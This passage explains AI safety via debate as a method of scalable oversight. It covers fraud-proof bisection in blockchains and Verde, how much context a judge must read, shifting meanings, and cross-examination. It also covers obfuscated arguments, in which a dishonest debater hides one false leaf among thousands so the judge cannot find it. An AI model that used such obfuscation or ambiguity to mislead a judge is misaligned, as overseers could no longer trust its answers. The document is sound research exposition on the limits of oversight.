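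Another rollup, Arbitrum One, uses a protocol called BoLD. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* explains that the parties first narrow their dispute to a block of transactions, then to a large step within that block, and finally to a small step within the large one. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, the cryptographer Victor Shoup estimated the cost of a simpler version that stops at a single block. Each of 26 halvings uses 500,000 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing, and checking a short cryptographic proof about the disputed block uses 300,000. The total is 13.3 million units, or about $2,600 at April 2025 prices.

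The final check accounts for only about 2% of that cost. Nearly all the rest comes from narrowing the dispute, because the blockchain has to store a new record for each halving. The whole path can therefore be expensive even when the leaf is cheap to decide.

Arbitrum also waits 6.4 days before it confirms a result, even if nobody disputes it, and a challenge can add up to another 6.4 days. The alternative is to attach a cryptographic proof to every result, which Shoup estimates could cost up to $14 million a year. In one design he considers, waiting for challenges would cost about $16 a year in lost interest on a deposit, as long as no challenges came. Actual disputes are rare, so most of the saving comes from the threat of one.

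Disputes about training neural networks are harder to referee, because a single training step can involve gigabytes of data. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a client who pays several providers to train the same network. The providers save the network's state at regular intervals and send the referee a hash of each saved state. The referee finds the first hashes that differ, and the providers repeat the training between that point and the previous save, this time saving more often. This continues until the dispute concerns a single training step.

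Arun and colleagues send many hashes at once instead of halving, because hashes are so short that sending up to a hundred together is quicker than exchanging them one by one. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which describes an earlier system called Truebit, also reduces the number of rounds by sending more data in each. If the parties compare 1,024 evenly spaced states in each round, they can search 2<sup>40</sup> steps in four rounds instead of 40.

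One training step still consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first one where their records differ. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the network. The referee has to run the operation only if the providers agree on it and its inputs but not on its output. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

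This works only if honest providers get exactly the same numbers, and they may not ordinarily do so. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics cards add in different orders, and a difference in the last digit changes the hash. The referee would then see a dispute even though nobody had cheated.

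Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order on all hardware. It made training a language model with a billion parameters 67% slower on a powerful A100 card and 374% slower on a smaller T4. They still consider this slowdown small, since even the best cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

### What makes a single step checkable

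All these systems need at least one honest party. If every provider in Verde cheats, the referee will accept one of their false results. Debate in general has the same requirement, but computations meet three conditions that most arguments don't.

Every step has a fixed meaning, so given the inputs, there is one correct output, which the referee and both parties calculate in the same way. Arun and colleagues had to build in this consistency because even arithmetic doesn't guarantee it, as the rounding problem shows. Claims in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and no software library can determine what "a decent room" in Bali means.

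Everyone knows the structure of the computation beforehand. In the committee example, the judge already knew that gate 5 was an AND gate and that its inputs came from gates 3 and 4, so none of the six bits was needed to convey this. If Alice could also have chosen how to connect the gates, the judge would have had to check whether her circuit answered the question. In an ordinary argument, the debaters choose the subclaims, so the judge has to check that those subclaims support the claim above them.

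The check also depends on a compact record of the state that nobody can change later. Alice had to write down all eight values before Bob pointed to one. Otherwise she could have waited until he chose gate 5 and then claimed that gate 3 had been 0, which would have made her value for gate 5 correct. Hashes fix the values in the same way for programs that are too long to write out.

Nehab and Teixeira found that a commitment to only the final result may be too weak when there are many parties. A cheater can endorse the correct result, defend it in a dispute, and then lose on purpose by reporting a false intermediate state. They prevent this by having each party commit at the start to a hash tree covering every state the program passes through.

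The theorem about PSPACE/poly also requires the judge to be a known circuit, because Alice writes out the calculation behind the judge's verdict. Nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge would need to inspect if the debaters could not use the judge's inner workings, as when the judge is a large language model. If the debaters had access to the model's parameters, they could in principle dispute its calculation step by step, since Verde's method works for running a network as well as for training one. This would establish what the model's verdict is, but not whether it is right.

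Questions about human values raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with "yes" or "no". Both the debaters and the judge can consult it. Bob can't point to a faulty gate inside a black box, so someone has to answer the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how adding such queries would change the judge's total effort. They also ask whether the logarithmic saving would remain if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether a third debater could further reduce the number of bits.

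They also ask whether debates between actual language models show this logarithmic scaling at all, and which of the protocols would work in practice. The paper reports no experiments on either question.

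## What the judge must still read to understand the last claim

The argument for an exponential saving measures the judge's effort by the number of claims to check, and it assumes that the judge can decide the last one from what is on the path. How much the judge must read to do that depends on the claim. Anyone who can divide can answer "Is 509 prime?" without knowing how the debaters got there. But one of the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI depended on the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". A judge who saw only the final claim could not have decided it, because the phrase has several reasonable readings, and a claim that uses it can be true on one and false on another.

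### Four kinds of context

Besides the last claim itself, a judge may need to read the claims that led to it, definitions, answers the debaters have already assumed, and source text.

In the tree for the trip to Bali, one leaf was "The rain there usually comes in short bursts." The word "there" means Bali only because the claims above it are about Bali. The judge also has to know what the leaf is meant to support. Short bursts of rain may suit someone who wants a warm holiday, but not someone planning an outdoor wedding. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote, the judge gets a single document with every round of the debate and should concentrate on the last one, but may have to read the earlier rounds to find out what its claims mean.

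Definitions can take up much more space, especially when they use terms that also need defining. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in these statements mean.

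Sometimes the judge doesn't need the definitions. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she is wrong. She can't avoid this by rejecting the other statements one after another, because she has already said where the first mistake was.

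Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they don't know whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. The check also relies on every word keeping the same meaning from one line to the next, and "the displacement due to the iceberg" has no fixed definition like the one mathematicians have given "functor".

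A leaf may also depend on answers to other questions. Suppose Alice claims that a traveller has lost their passport, because (A) it isn't in the left drawer and (B) it isn't in the right drawer. Bob knows the passport is in one of the drawers, but not which one. If he has to give each claim a separate probability, he can only say 50% for each. Multiplying these would give Alice a 25% chance of being right, although Bob knows she is wrong.

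Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), solve this problem with conditioning. When a debater asks and answers a series of questions, both debaters must treat that debater's earlier answers as true when they answer the later ones. Bob can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

A judge who missed the assumption behind Bob's second answer would think Bob was certain that the passport was in the right drawer. So the judge has to know which answers the debaters are taking for granted, including some from branches that the debate never followed. In a tree of width 3 and depth 6, a leaf could depend on two such answers at each level, or twelve in all.

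Finally, the judge may need to see source material, because argument alone can't settle some facts, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails. For questions about a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of the material, provided that these parts can't be faked.

The judge may need to see only a tiny part of the source. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. In their example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it. The judge still has to remember the rectangle and what each debater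 said about it to know what the pixel's colour proves.

Other leaves depend on the whole source. No single paragraph can show that a novel never mentions the narrator's name, or that a contract has no clause cancelling an earlier one.

### The path in words

A rough model with invented numbers shows how much this context matters. The tree has width q = 3 and depth d = 6. The question and top claim together take 200 words, and each claim below them takes 50. Each time the debaters expand a claim into subclaims, they add 40 words of definitions.

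At each level, the judge reads three subclaims and one set of definitions, which total 190 words. Six levels plus the question come to 1,340 words. The whole tree has 1,092 claims below the top one and 364 sets of definitions, so the judge would have to read 69,360 words to cover all of it, about 52 times as many.

A path of this length is close to what people have used in practice. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, each debater could write up to 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections in a round. A round therefore had at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, and six rounds would come to about 1,000 words.

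If the judge can't decide the leaf without reading a 20,000-word source, checking the path means reading 21,340 words and checking the whole tree means reading 89,360, so the ratio falls from about 52 to about 4. The ratio rises again in a deeper tree, because the source stays the same length. At depth 12, the tree and source together have about 50.5 million words, about 2,200 times as many as the 22,480 in the path and source. But the judge still has to read the source, which makes up 20,000 of those 22,480 words.

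Definitions are different because they can accumulate as the debate goes deeper. The table shows how many words the judge would read in three cases, excluding the source. In the first, each level needs 40 words of new definitions and the judge remembers the earlier ones. In the second, each level also repeats the definitions from the levels above, so the judge reads 40 words at the first level, 80 at the second and 120 at the third. In the last, the definitions double in length at each level, from 40 words to 80 to 160.

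| Depth | 40 words at each level | Earlier definitions repeated | Definitions double | Whole tree, 40 words per expanded claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,340 | 1,940 | 3,620 | 69,360 |
| 12 | 2,480 | 5,120 | 165,800 | 50 million |
| 20 | 4,000 | 11,600 | 42 million | 331 billion |

If the definitions take a fixed number of words at each level, the judge's reading grows in proportion to d. If each level repeats the earlier ones, it grows with d<sup>2</sup>. Even then, 11,600 words is still manageable at a depth where the tree has 331 billion.

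If the definitions double at each level, checking one path no longer saves the judge exponential effort. Reading the path at depth 20 would take about 2,800 hours at 250 words a minute. The path is still far shorter than the tree, but both grow exponentially with depth. Each extra level triples the number of leaves and almost doubles the length of the path, so the path grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power of 0.63, instead of as the logarithm of that number. If the definitions tripled at each level, the path would grow as fast as the number of leaves.

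The number of definitions could double in this way if explaining each unfamiliar term introduced two more. In most subjects, definitions probably share enough terms that their number grows more slowly. But the model shows that the judge may have a lot to read even when the path has few claims.

### How a short statement can change its meaning

Leaving out the context saves reading but can cause problems, as the iceberg debate shows. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the debaters disagree about what happens to the water level when the air escapes. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the level should stay the same.

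The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower when the air escaped, so its displacement would increase and the water would spill over. This sounds plausible because "its displacement" can mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice and the air together. The ice does sink and displace more water, but the escaped air no longer displaces any. The total stays the same, and only the total determines whether the water spills over.

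If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can say that "displacement" means the displacement of the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water will spill over, the dishonest one can say that it means the total displacement. Each half of the argument is correct on one reading of the word, but no single reading makes both halves correct.

Barnes and colleagues found more readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg". The iceberg may or may not include the air. "Due to" could refer to the space the ice takes up under water or to the water its weight pushes aside. Weight could mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up. The displacement could be of water, air or both. If every combination made sense, there would be 18 readings.

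The general pattern is an argument that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two readings. X is true on one reading but implies Y only on the other, which is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged.

A claim may have many readings. If there were only two, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant, but a debater has little space to distinguish many. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, which had to include the claim and two to four supporting claims. With four supporting claims, that leaves about 50 characters, or roughly eight words, for each statement.

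Correcting the trick takes more text than using it. In an example from Barnes and colleagues about the iceberg, an honest debater points out that the opponent earlier relied on an increase in the total displacement, but is now defending only an increase in the displacement of the ice. That takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance. Such corrections still didn't work reliably in practice, although volume and displacement are fairly simple concepts.

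The debaters could save characters by numbering pieces of text and referring back to them, as in "(3) implies (4)". The judge could trust these references to be accurate. This leaves the debaters more room but doesn't reduce the judge's reading, because the judge still has to look up (3) and (4).

The judge also cannot rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because the honest debater will inevitably do so too. Barnes and colleagues expect ambiguity wherever debate breaks a large problem into small pieces, because each piece loses the context that made its meaning clear. Breaking up the problem reduces how much the judge must read, but it also gives a dishonest debater more room to change meanings.

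### More readings than the debaters can separate

A theoretical limit underlies this problem. Barnes and colleagues point out that debate can't solve arbitrary problems that require a state, or memory contents, larger than the transcript the judge sees.

This is because a computer could work out the winner of any such debate the way it finds perfect play in Go, by trying one sequence of statements after another and storing only one transcript at a time. So a computer needs only about as much memory as one transcript takes up to settle anything that debate can settle, and debate can't settle problems that need more memory than that.

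When debaters repeatedly halve a long computation, they can only partly describe the memory at the midpoint if it is too large for the judge to read. Servers can commit to the whole state with a hash, but a phrase in ordinary language doesn't commit a debater to one exact meaning.

The first halving still works. Suppose a dishonest debater gives the correct starting state and a false final state, and describes the midpoint vaguely. Only one midpoint state follows from the start. Barnes and colleagues assume that only one leads to the claimed end, and the two must differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks about that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the second half must be wrong. If it matches the state that leads to the claimed end, the first half must be wrong. (The writeup has the two halves the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

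After another halving or two, the debaters may be arguing about a stretch whose beginning, midpoint and end are all vague. Suppose Alice says a courier was somewhere in the old town at eleven, at a hotel by the river at noon and in a museum at one. Some of those hotels are within an hour of the old town and others are within an hour of a museum, but none is within an hour of both. Bob knows the journey is impossible, but if he disputes the first half, Alice can say she meant a hotel near the old town, and if he disputes the second, she can say she meant one near a museum.

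In this example, Bob could ask for the name of the hotel. In a computation with a very large state, exponentially many possible midpoints may fit some version of the beginning and exponentially many others may fit some version of the end, though none fits both. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the honest debater can't find the faulty half with polynomially many questions.

A commenter on the writeup compares this to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks about it. The first player can cheat by switching to another word whenever the second gets close. If the new word fits all the earlier answers, there is no inconsistency yet for the second player to catch.

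### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to catch this kind of cheating. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of what happened afterwards, so its answer can't depend on which meaning has since become convenient.

Their example is a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). One way to get five is to count three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", so that 5 counts twice. When the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means, the copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater can dispute the claim that it contains two. If the copy had included 5, the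 honest debater would have disputed the step of adding the two counts.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from increased displacement to spilled water. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes. If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if necessary, show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

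All this happens outside the main debate. The judge reads only the exchange that a debater chooses to quote. The question and the answer can have at most 200 characters each, so one quoted exchange costs the judge about 70 words at most. In the model of the reading cost, quoting one at every level would add around 400 words to a path of 1,340. (Under the 2019 rules, the exchange takes the place of an argument, so the real increase would be smaller.)

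In theory, cross-examination also removes the limit on the size of the state. Suppose that, for every bit of every state in the computation, copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate give one answer more than half the time. The honest debater can then act as if the opponent had written down all those answers in advance. It keeps choosing a half that contains a mistake until only one step is left, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

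If the opponent then changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks an early copy of the opponent about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction. It can question roughly ten copies and quote the answer that best helps its case. If each copy independently has more than a 50% chance of giving the original answer, the chance that none of the ten gives it is less than one in a thousand.

With this addition, debate can reach NEXP instead of PSPACE. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions can be exponentially long, so no judge could read one. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which compares methods of supervising AI systems by complexity class, lists debate with cross-examination separately from ordinary debate. Its results are lower bounds, so the methods may be able to settle harder problems than it shows.

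This step up to NEXP adds little work for the judge but demands a lot of the debaters. Barnes and Christiano point out that the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater must also be able to predict how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this requirement by making the two debaters copies of the same system, so each knows what the other knows.

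Ten attempts could also help a dishonest debater. If the honest debater's copies answer carelessly 5% of the time, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer out of ten to quote to the judge. A commenter on the writeup also worries that a debater might ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even two honest copies would answer it differently.

Training may also be difficult. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict what they will say, and the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can secretly agree on a move. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the teams use, at least one team would want to change its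 own, so training might never converge.

Cross-examination takes much more effort with human debaters because nobody can copy a person. Barnes and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier round instead. If Bob gets an unexpected answer about something Alice said in round 2, the debaters go back to that round, Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there. This can take exponentially long unless both debaters act in good faith.

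Alternatively, each debater could have a teammate who waits outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and says what it meant. Bob's teammate then reads the whole debate, along with Alice's answer and her teammate's, and tries to guess which is which. Bob wins the debate if the guess is correct. Alice therefore has a reason to write clear notes about her meaning, which the debaters can see but the judge can't. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a debater who expected to lose could always demand such a test, since a blind guess would be right half the time.

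### Fixing the question and restating the argument

Cross-examination establishes what a debater meant, but the original question can be ambiguous too. For their physics problems, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who decides what the wording of the problem means. The definer knows about as much physics as the judge and may read similar problems to learn which simplifications are usual. The definer does not see the debate or the correct answer.

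This saves the debaters from arguing about the wording, but it takes another person's time, which a measure of the judge's reading would not include. It doesn't help with terms that the debaters introduce themselves. For a question such as "What should I do?", only the person asking can say what it means, and they may not know yet.

Even a clear claim can be awkward to call true or false. Barnes and Christiano give the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. They therefore ask judges which of two answers is better. This avoids some arguments about words, but the judge must read both answers.

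Another remedy is to write each claim so that the judge can understand it without the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements. In theory, such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, as long as the statements are of polynomial length. An amateur can judge a game of Go this way, by checking that each move follows the rules and then counting the final score. This works because the board shows nearly everything that matters about the earlier moves and stays the same size. An argument may have no equally compact summary, so each restatement could be longer than the last. Irving and colleagues also suspect that people would judge less well this way because it feels less natural.

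William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers how much an overseer might see in a related method, in which a person supervises an AI system by splitting a task into smaller ones and handing them to AI assistants. A "high-bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each piece and can look at as much of it as time allows. A "low-bandwidth" overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set.

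Christiano, who developed the method, speculated that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10<sup>30</sup> probably wouldn't. Saunders calculates that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. A single 50-word claim from the reading-cost model would be too long.

The limit is this severe for security reasons. An unusual input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn an overseer against the task, and the damage could spread from one overseer to the next. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, people could try to check that none of them has this effect.

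If a low-bandwidth overseer can receive only a finite set of inputs, one could record the overseer's response to each and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders therefore argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. People have knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task. A translator who sees a sentence in small fragments will translate it less well, even if every fragment is clear. Christiano accepts this loss for some tasks and hopes to make up for it by safely using outside help, such as human translators.

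Even the high-bandwidth version may be difficult. Saunders asks whether people could solve a math textbook problem if none of them understood the material and each had only 15 minutes with the book. The definitions take longer than 15 minutes to learn, and splitting the problem into smaller pieces doesn't shorten the definitions.

### Do the subclaims support the claim?

A judge also needs context when every subclaim is true. In the early debates at OpenAI, a dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and made only true statements within that framework. Alice might argue that a trip to Bali will be cheap because rooms, food and taxis there are cheap. If all three subclaims are true, Bob can't win by disputing any of them, even if the flight costs more than everything else combined.

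Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round, asking the judge which answer is better given all of that round's questions and answers. If Alice's subclaims don't support her claim, Bob can take the debate to this question and explain what she left out. They call this a "meta-debate", and it can branch into further subclaims like any other part of the tree.

The judge can't answer this question without reading all the subclaims in the round. The model of how much the judge reads already includes them in the path. If the judge read only the definitions and the disputed claim at each level, the path would be 740 words long instead of 1,340. A judge who trusted Bob to object wherever the support was weak could read the neighbouring subclaims only at the level where Bob objected, which would add 100 words instead of 600.

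If each claim had a hundred subclaims, the judge would have to read 5,000 words for a single level, not counting definitions. Alice could also use the hundred true statements to hide that one was missing.

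## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The exponential saving depends on someone choosing the right path. In the prime-counting game, Bob could do this because he knew how many primes each half contained. Barnes told Filan that a judge who doesn't yet know which debater is right would only be guessing where to look, so debate relies on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. Under her team's rules, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without recovering them.

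An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when people debated physics questions, and called such arguments obfuscated. An obfuscated argument has a few flawed steps, enough to make it invalid, but it is so large that neither debater can find them. Researchers had already known for years that perfect play might take more computing power than a real debater has. Barnes and Christiano observed that people defending a wrong answer in ordinary language could often create such a situation, and that doing so looked much like honest play.

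### One false leaf among a thousand

Formal logic shows how to hide a mistake in this way. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these would prove F, so at least one must be false. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. For example, F could be "2 + 2 = 5" and A could be "the coin under this cup shows heads". Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but he has to guess which of her claims to dispute.

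Alice then splits both claims again, using two more statements, B and C, that are also 50% likely. The arrow in the table means "if … then".

| Leaf | What Alice claims | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| 1.2 | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| 2.1 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| 2.2 | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

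Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each has a 25% chance of being false. For example, suppose A is false and B is true. Leaf 1.1 is then false because its first part is true and its second part is false. Leaf 1.2 is true because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. Both leaves under the second claim are true because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false.

With the wording in the table, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so only one leaf is false however many levels Alice adds. Supporting A with "B" and "B ⇒ A" would be simpler, but then "B" might be false even when A is true, and extra false leaves would give Bob more chances to catch her.

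A debate tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. A debater with unlimited computing power would know which statements were false and could reach the false leaf in ten rounds. If Bob has to guess in each round, he exposes the lie in about one debate in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of finding the false leaf, the judge would have to check about 973 different leaves, or about 3,070 if debates could end at leaves the judge had already seen. Each path is still short, but even without repeats the judge needs almost as many paths as there are leaves, so checking single paths no longer saves exponential effort.

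Training would hardly discourage this kind of lie. Alice would get away with it 99.9% of the time, so the penalty for being caught would have to be more than a thousand times the reward for each success. The judge's mistakes would also make it harder to distinguish honest from dishonest debating. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a dishonest Alice loses about 1.1%.

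### Factoring a large number

Barnes and Christiano give another example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two very large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

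The debaters could keep halving the range. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so about 1,024 halvings would leave a single number, which the judge could test by division. Machines could manage a debate of that length. But if Bob guesses at every halving, he will reach the factor about once in 2<sup>1024</sup> debates, and 2<sup>1024</sup> has 309 digits.

The honest debater can answer that a primality test shows RSA-2048 isn't prime, and give a proof that the test is reliable. But a dishonest opponent can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, although they don't know where.

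Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is right, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. Barnes also told Filan that the proof wouldn't be very long. The judge could learn to recognise and reject arguments like the one about factors, but other obfuscated arguments may be harder to spot; mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

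### Obfuscated arguments about physics

A judge would also see through the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 if a coin shows heads. In a realistic debate, Alice needs subclaims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano suggest that she look for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough to support her answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends both claims the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily defend another false claim.

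They wrote such argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first few splits did not show which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim. As far as they could tell, they could have done the same for every physics question they were studying.

The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logic and factoring examples prove that obfuscated arguments exist, but a few trees written by the researchers can't show how often such arguments would work on ordinary questions.

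Barnes and Christiano also wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Less than half of a tree already contained around 30 claims. The debaters barely disagreed about the leaves, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. If Alice says that a leaf is certain and Bob gives it 98%, the judge has to be more than 99% sure of it to consider Alice's figure closer. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often need at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

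One honest argument, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on a certain claim, because its writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. So a judge can also find a weak leaf in an argument for the right answer.

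### What the judge sees

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,024 leaves, and Bob says it contains a mistake but he can't find it. Either Alice is honest and every leaf is true, or she is dishonest and one leaf is false. If the judge considers these cases equally likely and checks a random leaf, finding it true raises the probability that Alice is honest from 50% to 50.02%. Finding a hundred true leaves raises it to 52.6%, and reaching 95% takes 971.

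No simple rule solves this. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw, but honest ones lose if the judge rejects every large argument that Bob says is flawed somewhere. Declaring a draw doesn't help much either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and Barnes worries about draws as much as dishonest wins, because debate would be useless if it always ended in a draw.

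An honest Alice could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in her argument. But that may not be true, or she may not know whether it is. Even if she does know, it may only be by intuition from seeing many similar problems, which she can't explain to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument was obfuscated, but the features they considered can also appear in honest arguments. An honest debater's argument may not match their real reasons for believing the answer, because experts often reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct and then have to justify it to a layperson in a completely different way. Honest arguments can also be so long and fragile that a single error anywhere would ruin them, as was true of the honest physics arguments.

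The underlying difficulty is that people can know much more than they can prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can reasonably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. AI systems may have the same trouble. Barnes describes a model that has learned to solve physics problems by looking at energy instead of forces, because this worked better in training. To defend the method in a debate, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent dispute one figure. But neither debater would remember how well the method had worked on every example.

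*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, models an AI system whose reasoning is much shorter than the explanation a person would need. Suppose its reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. If Bob can pick out a wrong step, Alice has to write only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that justify the disputed one. But if she claims to know the answers to 1,000 questions that neither of them can answer, Bob may have to check the justification for every one, which brings the total back to a million steps.

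### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. The argument must therefore be either fairly small or so robust that it fails only when many of its parts are wrong. For example, if an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its leaves are false, checking about 29 random leaves gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, even among a million. Li and colleagues point out that a single mistake is much easier to hide in an argument that needs every subclaim to be true.

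An argument counts as "small" relative to the computation available in training, so a small argument may still be too large for a person to follow unaided. Even so, Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are small or robust enough.

They also revised their view of what debate could achieve in theory. The proofs that debate could reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters work in polynomial time, they say, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, making random choices and accepting a small risk of error. MA is close to NP, the class that Demski's proposal could handle. It excludes exponentially large arguments because Merlin couldn't write them down.

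This is only an analogy, but Barnes and Christiano think the limit caused serious problems in debates between people and could be a significant obstacle for AI systems.

### Writing the whole argument down

One reader suggested that both debaters begin by writing a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and could then quote short passages from it. If the honest debater quoted a passage and said it had no support, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that supported it.

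Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and said it is close to how they imagine debate in practice. But it reaches only MA because it is limited to arguments short enough to write down. They had also pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, a complicated debate may be unnecessary. The debaters could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them from beginning to end.

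The debate could still save the human judge a lot of work. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, Bob could check every leaf, provided he can decide them as the judge would, and then show the judge the false one, which is the only leaf the judge would have to decide. A tree of depth 40 has about a trillion leaves, too many for Bob to check. How much work the debaters can do therefore limits how large a tree the judge can settle by looking at one path.

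### Showing that an argument is suspect

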